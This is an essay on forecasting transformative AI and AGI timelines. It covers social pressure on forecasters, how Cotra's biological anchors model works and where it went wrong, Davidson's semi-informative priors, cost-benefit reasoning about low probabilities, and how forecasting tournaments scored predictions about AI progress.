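In an online exchange after Cotra's report, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that short timelines carry more stigma than long ones because the public finds them crazier. He also thought that people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so, or were evasive about their reasons for fear of helping someone build it. That would skew the published forecasts as a group even if each one were honest. Suppose five forecasters expect AGI in 2030 and five expect it in 2050. If three of the first group keep quiet, the average published date is about 2044, instead of 2040 if all ten had published.

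Kokotajlo's evidence included a poll attached to one of his essays, in which he asked readers for their "inside view", meaning what their own reasoning implied, and for their view after taking other people's opinions into account. The inside views gave notably earlier dates. He called this weak evidence, and it is, because people who learn that others disagree with them have a good reason to move towards the others' view. The gap would indicate distortion only if those others were also holding back. His debate opponent had the opposite worry, that belief in AGI within 20 years was spreading although hardly anyone had defended it in public.

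People can also hide early dates for reasons other than embarrassment. One person replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky's December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a confidential 2018 talk by people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept private, because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get into without also concluding that it was dangerous.

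Forecasters may distrust an early date simply because it surprises them. In *Updating my AI timelines*, one forecaster regrets not trusting their own model, which predicted human-level language models by 2030. But this forecaster had a technical reason for doubt, because they had expected one type of problem to be a serious barrier until they tried ChatGPT and similar systems.

### Communities, employers and funders

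Jessica Taylor argues that short timelines attract money and attention, which implies pressure towards early dates. Employers could add to this pressure. Anthropic has officially predicted that "powerful AI", which it compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What’s up with Anthropic predicting* finds key parts of the definition unclear, but an employee who published a median of 2045 would still be contradicting the company. This gives employees a plausible reason to shade their forecasts, though it isn't evidence that any of them have.

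Cotra described pressure from her own community in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Most of her social group believed at a gut level that transformative AI would arrive soon, and for many of them this belief probably justified devoting their careers to AI risk. For two years she constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, though most economists and machine learning researchers would have called them too early. She noticed that she was less curious about their objections than she should have been, and that she spent much more time imagining fast progress than slow. But she also felt an incentive to revise her forecast too little, because a big revision would make the earlier one look unreasonable.

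Forecasters in such a community also copy one another. *Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of two forums named the people they deferred to most. They named themselves and Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else. If Cotra's forecast was too early or too late, many other people's forecasts were probably wrong in the same direction, and their agreement with her was not independent support.

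Even if experts publish their honest forecasts, the public can also get the wrong impression from which forecasts communities choose to repeat. According to *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, the median expert in surveys gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which is later than people commonly report.

A charity that funds work on AI risk gives applicants a reason to say that AI is near. Yudkowsky, by contrast, argued that Open Philanthropy's money and reputation supported the belief that AGI was about 30 years away and had less than a 10% chance of ending in ruin, and that researchers knew implicitly what the funder wanted to hear.

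Several people with inside knowledge replied. One, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a 30-year median fairly summarised the funder's view in about 2020, but also remembered one of the funder's staff refusing to state an opinion so that grantees wouldn't adapt their views to it. Another pointed out that much of the grant-making was a bet on AI arriving in less than 30 years, as Karnofsky had said in 2016. Neither side is neutral, since Open Philanthropy had supported the work of some of the people who replied, and Yudkowsky's institute had sought its money.

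### How the biological anchors report works

Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, while she worked at Open Philanthropy. The report estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI system that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. Cotra asked readers not to share the report's main graphs widely, because the numbers were still changing and the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

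According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nobody had trained such a model, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing that brain.

That question has several possible answers, which she called anchors. Two of them count computation directly, either in one brain from birth to age 32 or in every nervous system since the first neurons evolved. The other four assume that the model would compute about as much per "subjective second" as a brain does. A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. For these anchors,

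training computation = FLOP per subjective second × number of training examples × subjective seconds per example.

The number of examples depends on the size of the model. The last factor is the "horizon length", roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. One second may be enough when a model is learning to predict the next word, but a skill whose results take months to appear would need far longer. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anything from one second to a billion seconds, and the estimate grows in proportion to it.

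The table gives Epoch AI's figures for each anchor. The last column, from a reply to Yudkowsky's post, shows how quickly Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the requirement.

| Anchor | Basis | Weight | Median FLOP | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, up to 17 minutes per example | 15% | 10^32 | 3 years |
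| Genome | Brain's speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 20% | 10^37 | 2 years |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took somewhat more than 10^23 FLOP to train.

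She then projected what developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability that developers could afford the required computation by then. It came to about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

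Her forecasts have since moved earlier. In August 2022 her median for transformative AI was about 2040, and she gave a 35% chance by 2036, up from 15% two years before. The main reason was that she now required a less capable system. She had imagined one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because that research could soon produce systems able to do the rest. She later gave a median of 2031 or 2032 for a milestone weaker than transformative AI.

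### What went wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and found that most of it had held up. Cotra had more or less predicted the enormous growth in spending on data centres. The strange anchors mattered less than critics expected because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changed the result.

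The big mistake was underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra's figures implied that they would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the research group Epoch AI later measured a factor of about 3. Together with growth in computation, that raised overall progress from a factor of 3.6 a year to 10.7, which cuts the time needed to close a trillionfold gap from about 22 years to about 12. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, it predicted AGI in 2030.

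Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on this input. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two years or more, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities a transformative model would need. Alexander notes that later research pointed the other way, finding that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like that image test.

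The forecast of how fast AI would improve on the way to 2050 was wrong, but it is too early to judge the 2050 date itself.

### Did Cotra have an answer in mind?

A commenter on Alexander's review proposed another explanation, that social pressure might have more or less settled Cotra's conclusion in advance. In that case, if she had got the algorithms right, she would have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. The commenter was accusing her only of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it more to thinking and conversation than to events. The commenter conceded that the revision came before ChatGPT, which changed opinion much more.

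Alexander answered that he had looked into this and now believed it less. He said the image-recognition study was practically the only one available, so Cotra had little choice about using it, and nearly everything else was right. The arithmetic mostly supports him. Halving every 16 months means improving about 1.7 times a year. If Cotra had used that figure unchanged, closing the trillionfold gap would still have taken about 18 years, so her adjustment accounts for roughly 40% of the delay that the algorithm estimate caused. She made the adjustment openly and added that many readers would want to change it.

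The reader replied that Cotra had plenty of other choices. Her 2022 update shortened her timeline in about five ways, none of which was simply to assume faster algorithms. Kokotajlo recalls going through her spreadsheet at the time, changing each number to one he believed, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky thinks a method that can produce either 2030 or 2050 suggests that the intuition comes first and the numbers afterwards. *Open Thread 422* includes another reader's example of this looseness. Cotra had estimated how far machine learning lagged behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are little evidence about AI in 2020.

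This evidence shows that Cotra could have steered the model towards an acceptable date, but not that she did. Her known errors did make her dates later. She underestimated algorithmic progress, ignored the growing length of training runs, and started with a figure for computation per dollar that she later found was nearly ten times too low. But if each error was equally likely to go either way, three would all go the same way a quarter of the time. People also looked for errors after deciding that her dates were too late, so they were more likely to find errors that made the dates later.

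The charge that social pressure shaped Cotra's forecasts is hard to test because almost any history would fit it. If she had kept the date she gave in 2020, critics could have said she was defending a respectable number. When she moved it, they could say she was following her friends. Unconscious motives leave no record, and nobody can rerun 2020 with a different estimate for algorithms to see whether she would have changed something else. It's also unclear whose approval she was supposed to be seeking. A median of 2050 seemed late to Kokotajlo but was earlier than the dates in most surveys of machine learning researchers. The charge would be testable only if someone had said beforehand which audience mattered and what date it would accept.

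*Bio Anchors*, a page on a wiki about Alexander's blog, describes a more specific suspicion of Yudkowsky's. An old observation, attributed to Charles Platt, is that people always put AGI about 30 years away, and in 2020 Cotra put it in 2050. The defence in Cotra's report was that the same method would also have given a date near 2050 in earlier years. Her later dates don't fit Platt's pattern, since in 2022 her median was 18 years away.

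### How to detect shading

An experiment could separate what forecasters believe from what they are willing to sign. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but thinks colleagues would find s more respectable. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for reporting q instead of p grows with (q − p)². If embarrassment grows in the same way with (q − s)², the forecaster does best by reporting

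q = (wp + cs) / (w + c),

where w is the weight they give to accuracy and c the weight they give to embarrassment. Someone who believes 40%, thinks 10% is respectable and cares equally about both will report 25%. Tripling the reward for accuracy raises the report to 32.5%. Anonymity removes the embarrassment and raises it to 40%.

The formula is only illustrative, but it can guide the design of an experiment. Organisers could randomly assign several hundred forecasters to answer under their own names or anonymously, and pay half of each group for accuracy. Payment makes people think harder, which could change their answers even without social pressure. But if payment changes the signed forecasts much more than the anonymous ones, social pressure is the likely cause. The questions would have to resolve within a year or two, because the prospect of payment in 2050 would do little to motivate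 forecasters. The result might not apply to longer-range forecasts, where people have less fear of being proved wrong.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI timelines. Kokotajlo's poll and comparisons of survey answers with public statements are among the closest substitutes. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, Bensinger cites a 2021 survey of researchers working on long-term AI topics at organisations such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Of the respondents, 91% gave at least a 10% chance that AI systems not doing what people wanted would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. He thought that machine learning researchers in general sounded far less worried in public than their own survey answers implied. But those answers are about danger rather than timelines. A proper test would compare the same person's private and published timelines.

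At least one forecaster has disclosed publishing probabilities that differ from what they believe overall. In a footnote quoted in *Broad Timelines*, they explain that they usually publish probabilities close to their own independent view, to avoid a cascade in which everyone defers to everyone else. After deferring to others, their median is somewhat later than the one they publish, but this difference has nothing to do with fear. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* proposes that all forecasters say where their numbers come from, even if they simply adopted Cotra's.

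Before publishing, forecasters could also leave a dated private forecast with a third party, to be released later. For a model like Cotra's, they could choose and record every input before calculating the result. Physicists do something similar when they hide the final value of a measurement until they have chosen how to analyse the data. Cotra could still have revised her inputs after seeing the date her model produced, but readers would have known which ones she changed.

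Researchers can test for this using forecasters' past revisions, without a new experiment. If a forecaster believes today that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, they should expect their future estimates for 2035 to average 20% as well. Otherwise they should change the number now. Someone whose revisions nearly always go the same way may be updating too slowly, as Cotra suspected of herself. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year AI could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A few weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised that to more than 100 hours.

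Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have revised their timelines in both directions. One of them moved their AGI forecast back from 2031 to 2033 during 2025. Then, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revisions in both directions are mildly reassuring, but a few of them prove little about any one person. Pooling many forecasters helps less than it seems to, because they all react to the same news, and a run of surprisingly capable models would move even honest forecasts in the same direction.

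## How much evidence should a speculative forecast need?

Many people find the claim that AI could transform society within a few decades too wild to believe, however carefully the forecaster reached it. Karnofsky had reacted the same way, and in a 2021 essay on the burden of proof he said he thought this reaction often reflects a sensible habit. When a founder says that a startup will be the next Google, listeners can doubt it without finding a flaw in the business plan, because they know that hardly any startups become Google. That knowledge gives them a prior, the probability of a claim before anyone considers the detailed evidence. A claim with a lower prior needs stronger evidence.

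### Three ways to set the prior

Karnofsky's boldest claim was that the 21st century had a 15–30% chance of being the most important in human history, mainly because of AI. A sceptic can answer by assuming that every century is equally likely to be the most important. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If their future is about as long as their past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so a given century has at best a 1 in 1,000 chance. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it might, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

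Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, shows how heavy this burden is. The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. To get from 1 in 1,000 to 15%, Karnofsky would need evidence about 176 times more likely if he were right than if he were wrong. From 1 in 10 million, he would need evidence about 1.8 million times more likely.

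Karnofsky replied that people know too much about this century to treat it as one drawn at random. If humanity has billions of years ahead, people alive now are among the very first, and early choices could matter more. The world economy has also grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history. Whether these facts go into the prior or count as later evidence, the final probability is the same as long as nobody counts them twice. The objection is also a weak argument against forecasts of transformative AI this century, because AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did even if a later century mattered more.

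Sceptics can also point out that the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries, while Karnofsky thought that AI able to automate science might raise that to 100% or more. In 2021 growth in rich countries was stagnating. He found this a reasonable objection, especially to forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly sped up, and one model that extends the acceleration predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

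That model does not fit changes as sudden as the Industrial Revolution well, and researchers dispute whether growth accelerated continuously or jumped between a few separate periods. Someone who looks back 200 years will therefore start out much more sceptical than someone who looks back 10,000. Steady growth is also weak evidence about timing if acceleration would begin only once AI could do most research by itself.

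Karnofsky also considered the history of AI hype, but thought that one early period of excessive optimism didn't justify a large burden of proof. The remaining prior uses only the record of effort on AI. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and later learned only how much effort had gone into AI each year and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

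### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem in the 18th century. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for a run of failures.

Suppose that each year of AI research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and that before the research starts, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each failure makes the high values less plausible. After n years of failure, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2), so the chance of another failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. To find the chance of m more failures in a row, multiply these fractions together. Almost everything cancels, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance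 of at least one success within m years is therefore

1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1).

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) counts 65 years of failure from 1956 to 2021, which makes the chance of success in the next year 1/67, or about 1.5%. The same formula gives 15/81, or about 19%, for the 15 years to 2036. Davidson forecast from 2020 instead of 2021 and got 20%.

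So a person who knew almost nothing about AI would give AGI nearly a one-in-five chance by 2036. But in 1956, when n was 0, the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd. Those early figures also depend on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one attempt. If each month counts as an attempt, the chance within ten years rises to 99%. *A Natural Law of Succession*, a 1995 paper on estimating probabilities, notes that critics have faulted Laplace's law for giving novel events both too much and too little probability.

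Davidson kept the method but changed the starting point. If the chance in the first year is 1 in N, the formula becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's best guess for N was 300, which reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 19% to 15/379, or about 4%.

Changing N also affects how much the record of failure matters. Under Laplace's rule, 65 years of failure cut the chance of AGI in the next year from 1 in 2 to 1 in 67, but under Davidson's version they cut it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 365. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from its failure to appear in the first 65 years. The objection that researchers have been trying for decades is therefore weak on its own. To justify a probability far below 4%, a sceptic would need to have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many hundreds of years, or have other evidence against it.

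### Choosing the reference class

Davidson chose 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with several reference classes, sets of past cases that might resemble it. He thought the most relevant class was technology that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then allowed for the failures missing from the list. The table shows how much the choice of class matters. Its last column applies the formula to the 16 years from the end of 2020.

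| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology a serious field set out to build, optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 12% |
| The same class, conservative estimate | 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| The same class, lower bound | 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% |
| High-impact technology that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 8.9% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 7.7% |
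| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6.4% |

The last class has the best data, because the research group AI Impacts had studied how long notable conjectures take to resolve. But Davidson considered it the least informative, since proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Inventions that transformed society are more like AGI in their effects, but there are perhaps only two. He called all his arguments for the first-year chance "fairly weak".

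Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. These would point to a lower probability, though people did eventually fly to the moon. He replied that AI, unlike the philosopher's stone, had a serious scientific field working on it, and that the human brain shows general intelligence is possible. These differences justify a higher probability for AGI than for the stone, but they don't show how much higher.

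Some readers disputed the starting point. In a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, one participant argued for a high first-year chance because people were optimistic before the Dartmouth workshop. Another participant agreed that this was some reason for a higher figure, but not one near 50%, because even the best examples of rapid progress took more than 50 years on average. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* thought the idea of a first trial made no sense, let alone giving it a probability. Davidson granted that research attempts aren't really independent. When he modelled AGI as several problems that researchers must all solve, he got probabilities up to about twice as high, so treating the attempts as independent matters less than the choice of N.

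Calendar years are also a crude measure of effort. In other versions of the model, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computation used for the largest AI system, as a separate attempt. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain unusually many attempts. His central estimate rose from 4% to 8% when he counted research and to 15% when he counted computation. He combined the three versions, put an initial 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. For 2100 his central estimate was only 20%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) places the framework's central estimates between the 2030s and the middle of the century, much earlier than Davidson's own.

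Karnofsky, who ran the organisation that published Davidson's report, gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036. To reach 10% from Davidson's 8%, he needed evidence only about 1.3 times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Starting from 1%, the factor would be 11, still far below the 176 or 1.8 million that a sceptic could demand by counting centuries. The choice of starting probability can therefore make the burden of proof trivial or enormous before anyone considers how AI works.

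None of these figures is a forecast for someone who knows how AI has developed. Laplace took the world to be about 5,000 years old, so his rule gave the sun a 1 in 1,826,215 chance of not rising the next day. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that critics called this absurd but ignored his explanation that anyone who understood astronomy should be far more confident that the sun would rise. Similarly, Davidson left out everything AI systems could do. His estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, whether AI had stagnated or improved rapidly in the meantime.

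### Believing a forecast and studying it

Karnofsky distrusted any rule that dismisses claims for sounding wild or lacking expert support. He argued that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and such a rule would lead them to conclude that they don't. But a rule that is wrong in one century and right in a thousand others would be right nearly all the time. It could still be disastrous if people used it to decide what to investigate, because it might stop them from checking whether their century was the exception.

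A forecaster may ask people to believe a forecast, to study the question or to act on the forecast, and each request needs different support. Believing that transformative AI will arrive by 2036 means, at a minimum, thinking it more likely than not. Studying the question requires only some chance of learning something useful. Rob Bensinger draws a related distinction between cautious predictions and cautious decisions. High stakes can justify investigating a danger on weaker evidence, but they don't make the danger more probable.

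The philosopher of science Peter Achinstein, in *Speculation: Within and About Science* (2018), describes speculating as introducing an assumption without knowing of evidence for it. He rejects Newton's advice never to speculate, but also the views that scientists may speculate as long as they go on to test the idea, or may speculate as wildly as they like. He thinks the right standard depends on the scientist's purpose and on what is known at the time. In 1860, for instance, James Clerk Maxwell could reasonably calculate how a gas would behave if it consisted of tiny colliding particles, which nobody could observe, before he had grounds to believe in them. His own experiments later confirmed one surprising result, that a gas's resistance to flow does not depend on its density.

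Achinstein's earlier work set a much stricter standard. He argued that a fact is evidence for a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more likely than not, because evidence should give people a good reason to believe. By that standard, a fact that leaves the probability of transformative AI at 5% is not evidence that it is coming. Many philosophers would instead count any fact that raises the probability as evidence. Both sides can agree that people shouldn't believe a claim with a 5% probability, but that it may still be worth investigating.

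In *Science & Speculation* (2021), Adrian Currie objects to defining speculation only by its lack of evidence, because that doesn't help separate productive speculation from the bad kind. He looks instead at what a speculation is for. Cotra's biological anchors report, for example, drew attention to the speed of algorithmic progress as an important and poorly measured quantity, which Epoch AI later measured. The report was useful for that purpose even though its figure was wrong, but quoting its median of 2050 as an established date would have been a bad use of it.

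Researchers who treat any discussion of AGI as irresponsible until somebody proves that AGI is near are demanding as much evidence to study the possibility as they would need to believe it. If everyone did this, nobody could collect the evidence they are asking for.

### "If" and "then"

Studying speculative technologies can also divert scarce ethical concern from technologies already in development, as the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007). He was writing about ethicists who debated distant uses of nanotechnology, such as machines that would enhance the human mind. In his account, they begin by saying that if such a technology arrives, it will raise grave problems. By the end of the argument, they have dropped the "if" and treat the problems as needing attention now.

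It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. Someone might argue that if AI systems learn to improve themselves, they could soon surpass everyone, and then ask who should control the superintelligence, as though its arrival were settled. One way to avoid this is to estimate the probability of each step, as Karnofsky does in his essay. He gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance this century. If it came, he gave at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and in that case at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these gives about one in six. This shows how much doubt accumulates over the three steps, though the result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it.

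In *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), Rebecca Roache replied to critics of speculative ethics, arguing that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction and thought ethicists should concentrate on the problems where they could do the most good, even if those weren't current problems or the most likely future ones.

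Roache's principle is hard to fault, but it doesn't remove Nordmann's worry. To know where attention would do the most good, ethicists have to compare an uncertain future benefit with a visible present one. They can easily exaggerate the future benefit if they forget how uncertain it is, so they need at least rough probabilities to make the comparison.

### When 5% is enough

Suppose a government could spend $20 billion on precautions that would prevent $100 billion of damage if transformative AI arrived within ten years, and achieve nothing otherwise. The precautions are worth the money only if the chance of arrival in that time is above 20%, because 20% of $100 billion is $20 billion. If the government's best estimate is 5%, they would prevent $5 billion of damage on average, so it should not buy them.

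Suppose that a $10 million study has a 10% chance of raising the estimate to 41% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 1%. The average is still 5%, as it has to be. If the estimate rises to 41%, the precautions would cost $20 billion and save an average of $41 billion, a gain of $21 billion. A 10% chance of that gain is worth $2.1 billion, which is 210 times the cost of the study.

The government can therefore justify the study without believing that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. It could even justify the precautions at a probability of 41%, which is still less likely than not, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

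This reasoning fails if the study can't change the decision. If it could move the estimate only from 5% to 8%, the government would refuse the precautions either way, and the study would be worth nothing to it. This is a serious problem for long-range forecasting, because a report whose results depend mostly on its readers' own assumptions may not move anyone's estimate far. When Kokotajlo put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet, for example, he got a median of about 2030 instead of her 2050. Funders would get more from studies that measure something forecasters disagree about.

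Large enough stakes can also make a forecast seem important however small its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of $100 billion in damage is worth $100,000 to prevent. If someone imagines damage of $100 quadrillion instead, preventing it is worth $100 billion, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger without a weapon talks a victim into handing over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. Estimates of 5% are much less vulnerable to this problem, but only if they have some basis, because an invented 5% can make any subject look urgent.

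A weakly supported estimate is a poor reason to spend $20 billion, but it can be a good reason to pay for the study. One more study would hardly change an estimate of 5% based on thousands of similar cases, but it could greatly change one based on a guess. If timelines are little better than guesswork, as critics complain, that is a reason to doubt the numbers and, where better evidence is available, to pay for research.

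The example also leaves out everything else the government could do with $10 million. Many speculative dangers might pass the same test, and so would some studies of harms AI already causes. Officials who compare a hundred rough estimates and fund the highest will tend to pick the most overestimated ones, so they should adjust the highest estimates downward. The study could even do harm by attracting publicity. The people close to Open Philanthropy who kept their short timelines quiet in 2018 feared that publicity would draw others into building AI.

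Precautions can also backfire, for instance by slowing careful developers but not reckless ones. Those that restrict what people may do also need the public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor call for. Requiring companies to report their largest training runs needs less justification than banning those runs, because it is less burdensome and a government can more easily reverse it.

The importance of a disagreement about timelines therefore depends on the price of the precautions. Erdil gave an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. If the $20 billion precautions protected against that event, Kokotajlo would buy them and Erdil would be undecided. If the same protection cost $5 billion, the threshold would fall to 5%, and both would buy it.

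## Scoring forecasts against what happened

A government choosing between Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% could try to weigh their arguments, which is hard for outsiders, or look up how their earlier forecasts turned out. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built a research programme on the idea that past results are a better guide than arguments. His tournaments in the 2010s produced the first superforecasters, who kept their lead over other volunteers year after year, regardless of their jobs. Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs similar exercises about AI.

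Judging forecasters by results also avoids the stigma, because a forecast's score doesn't depend on whether colleagues take its subject seriously. But nobody can score a forecast without an outcome, and the forecasts people argue about most concern events that haven't happened.

### From a probability to a score

A forecast question resolves when someone settles it as true or false under rules fixed in advance. Questions about whether an AI will reach a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad are easy to resolve. Each year the best secondary school students attempt six problems worth 42 points in total, and the organisers announce the score needed for gold. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system solved five of the problems and scored 35, the minimum for gold that year.

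Three years earlier the institute had asked forecasters when an AI would win gold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the actual outcome a 2.3% chance and experts had given it 8.6%. To calculate a Brier score, count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the forecast, and square the result:

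superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95

experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25, far better than either group. If no AI had won gold, both groups would have looked excellent, with scores of 0.0005 and 0.007.

One terrible score doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. Checking calibration takes many questions. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 of them should happen.

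Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Where it rains on half of all days, someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are useless and their Brier score is 0.25. Someone who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and is right nine times in ten, is equally well calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.09. The second forecaster scores better because their forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones.

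Brier scores are comparable only when people have answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters averaged 0.081 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of general forecasting ability. A worse average on questions about AI could mean that the forecasters were worse or that the questions were harder.

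### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Olympiad question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the widely differing estimates of extinction from AI. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts, and rewarded both accuracy and persuasion. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

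Both groups badly underestimated AI. Besides the Olympiad question, three of the resolved questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
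| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four surprises were all in the same direction, but they weren't independent. Each outcome depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so anyone who misjudged that would have been wrong about all four. The results are strong evidence that the superforecasters were wrong about that one trend, and weaker evidence that they are generally overconfident.

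Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their advantage on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

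Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance, while a sample of educated members of the public did far worse. However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

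### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the institute started a panel, usually called LEAP, that answers new questions about AI every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. More of the experts worked at think tanks (97) than in computer science (63), and another 60 were economists.

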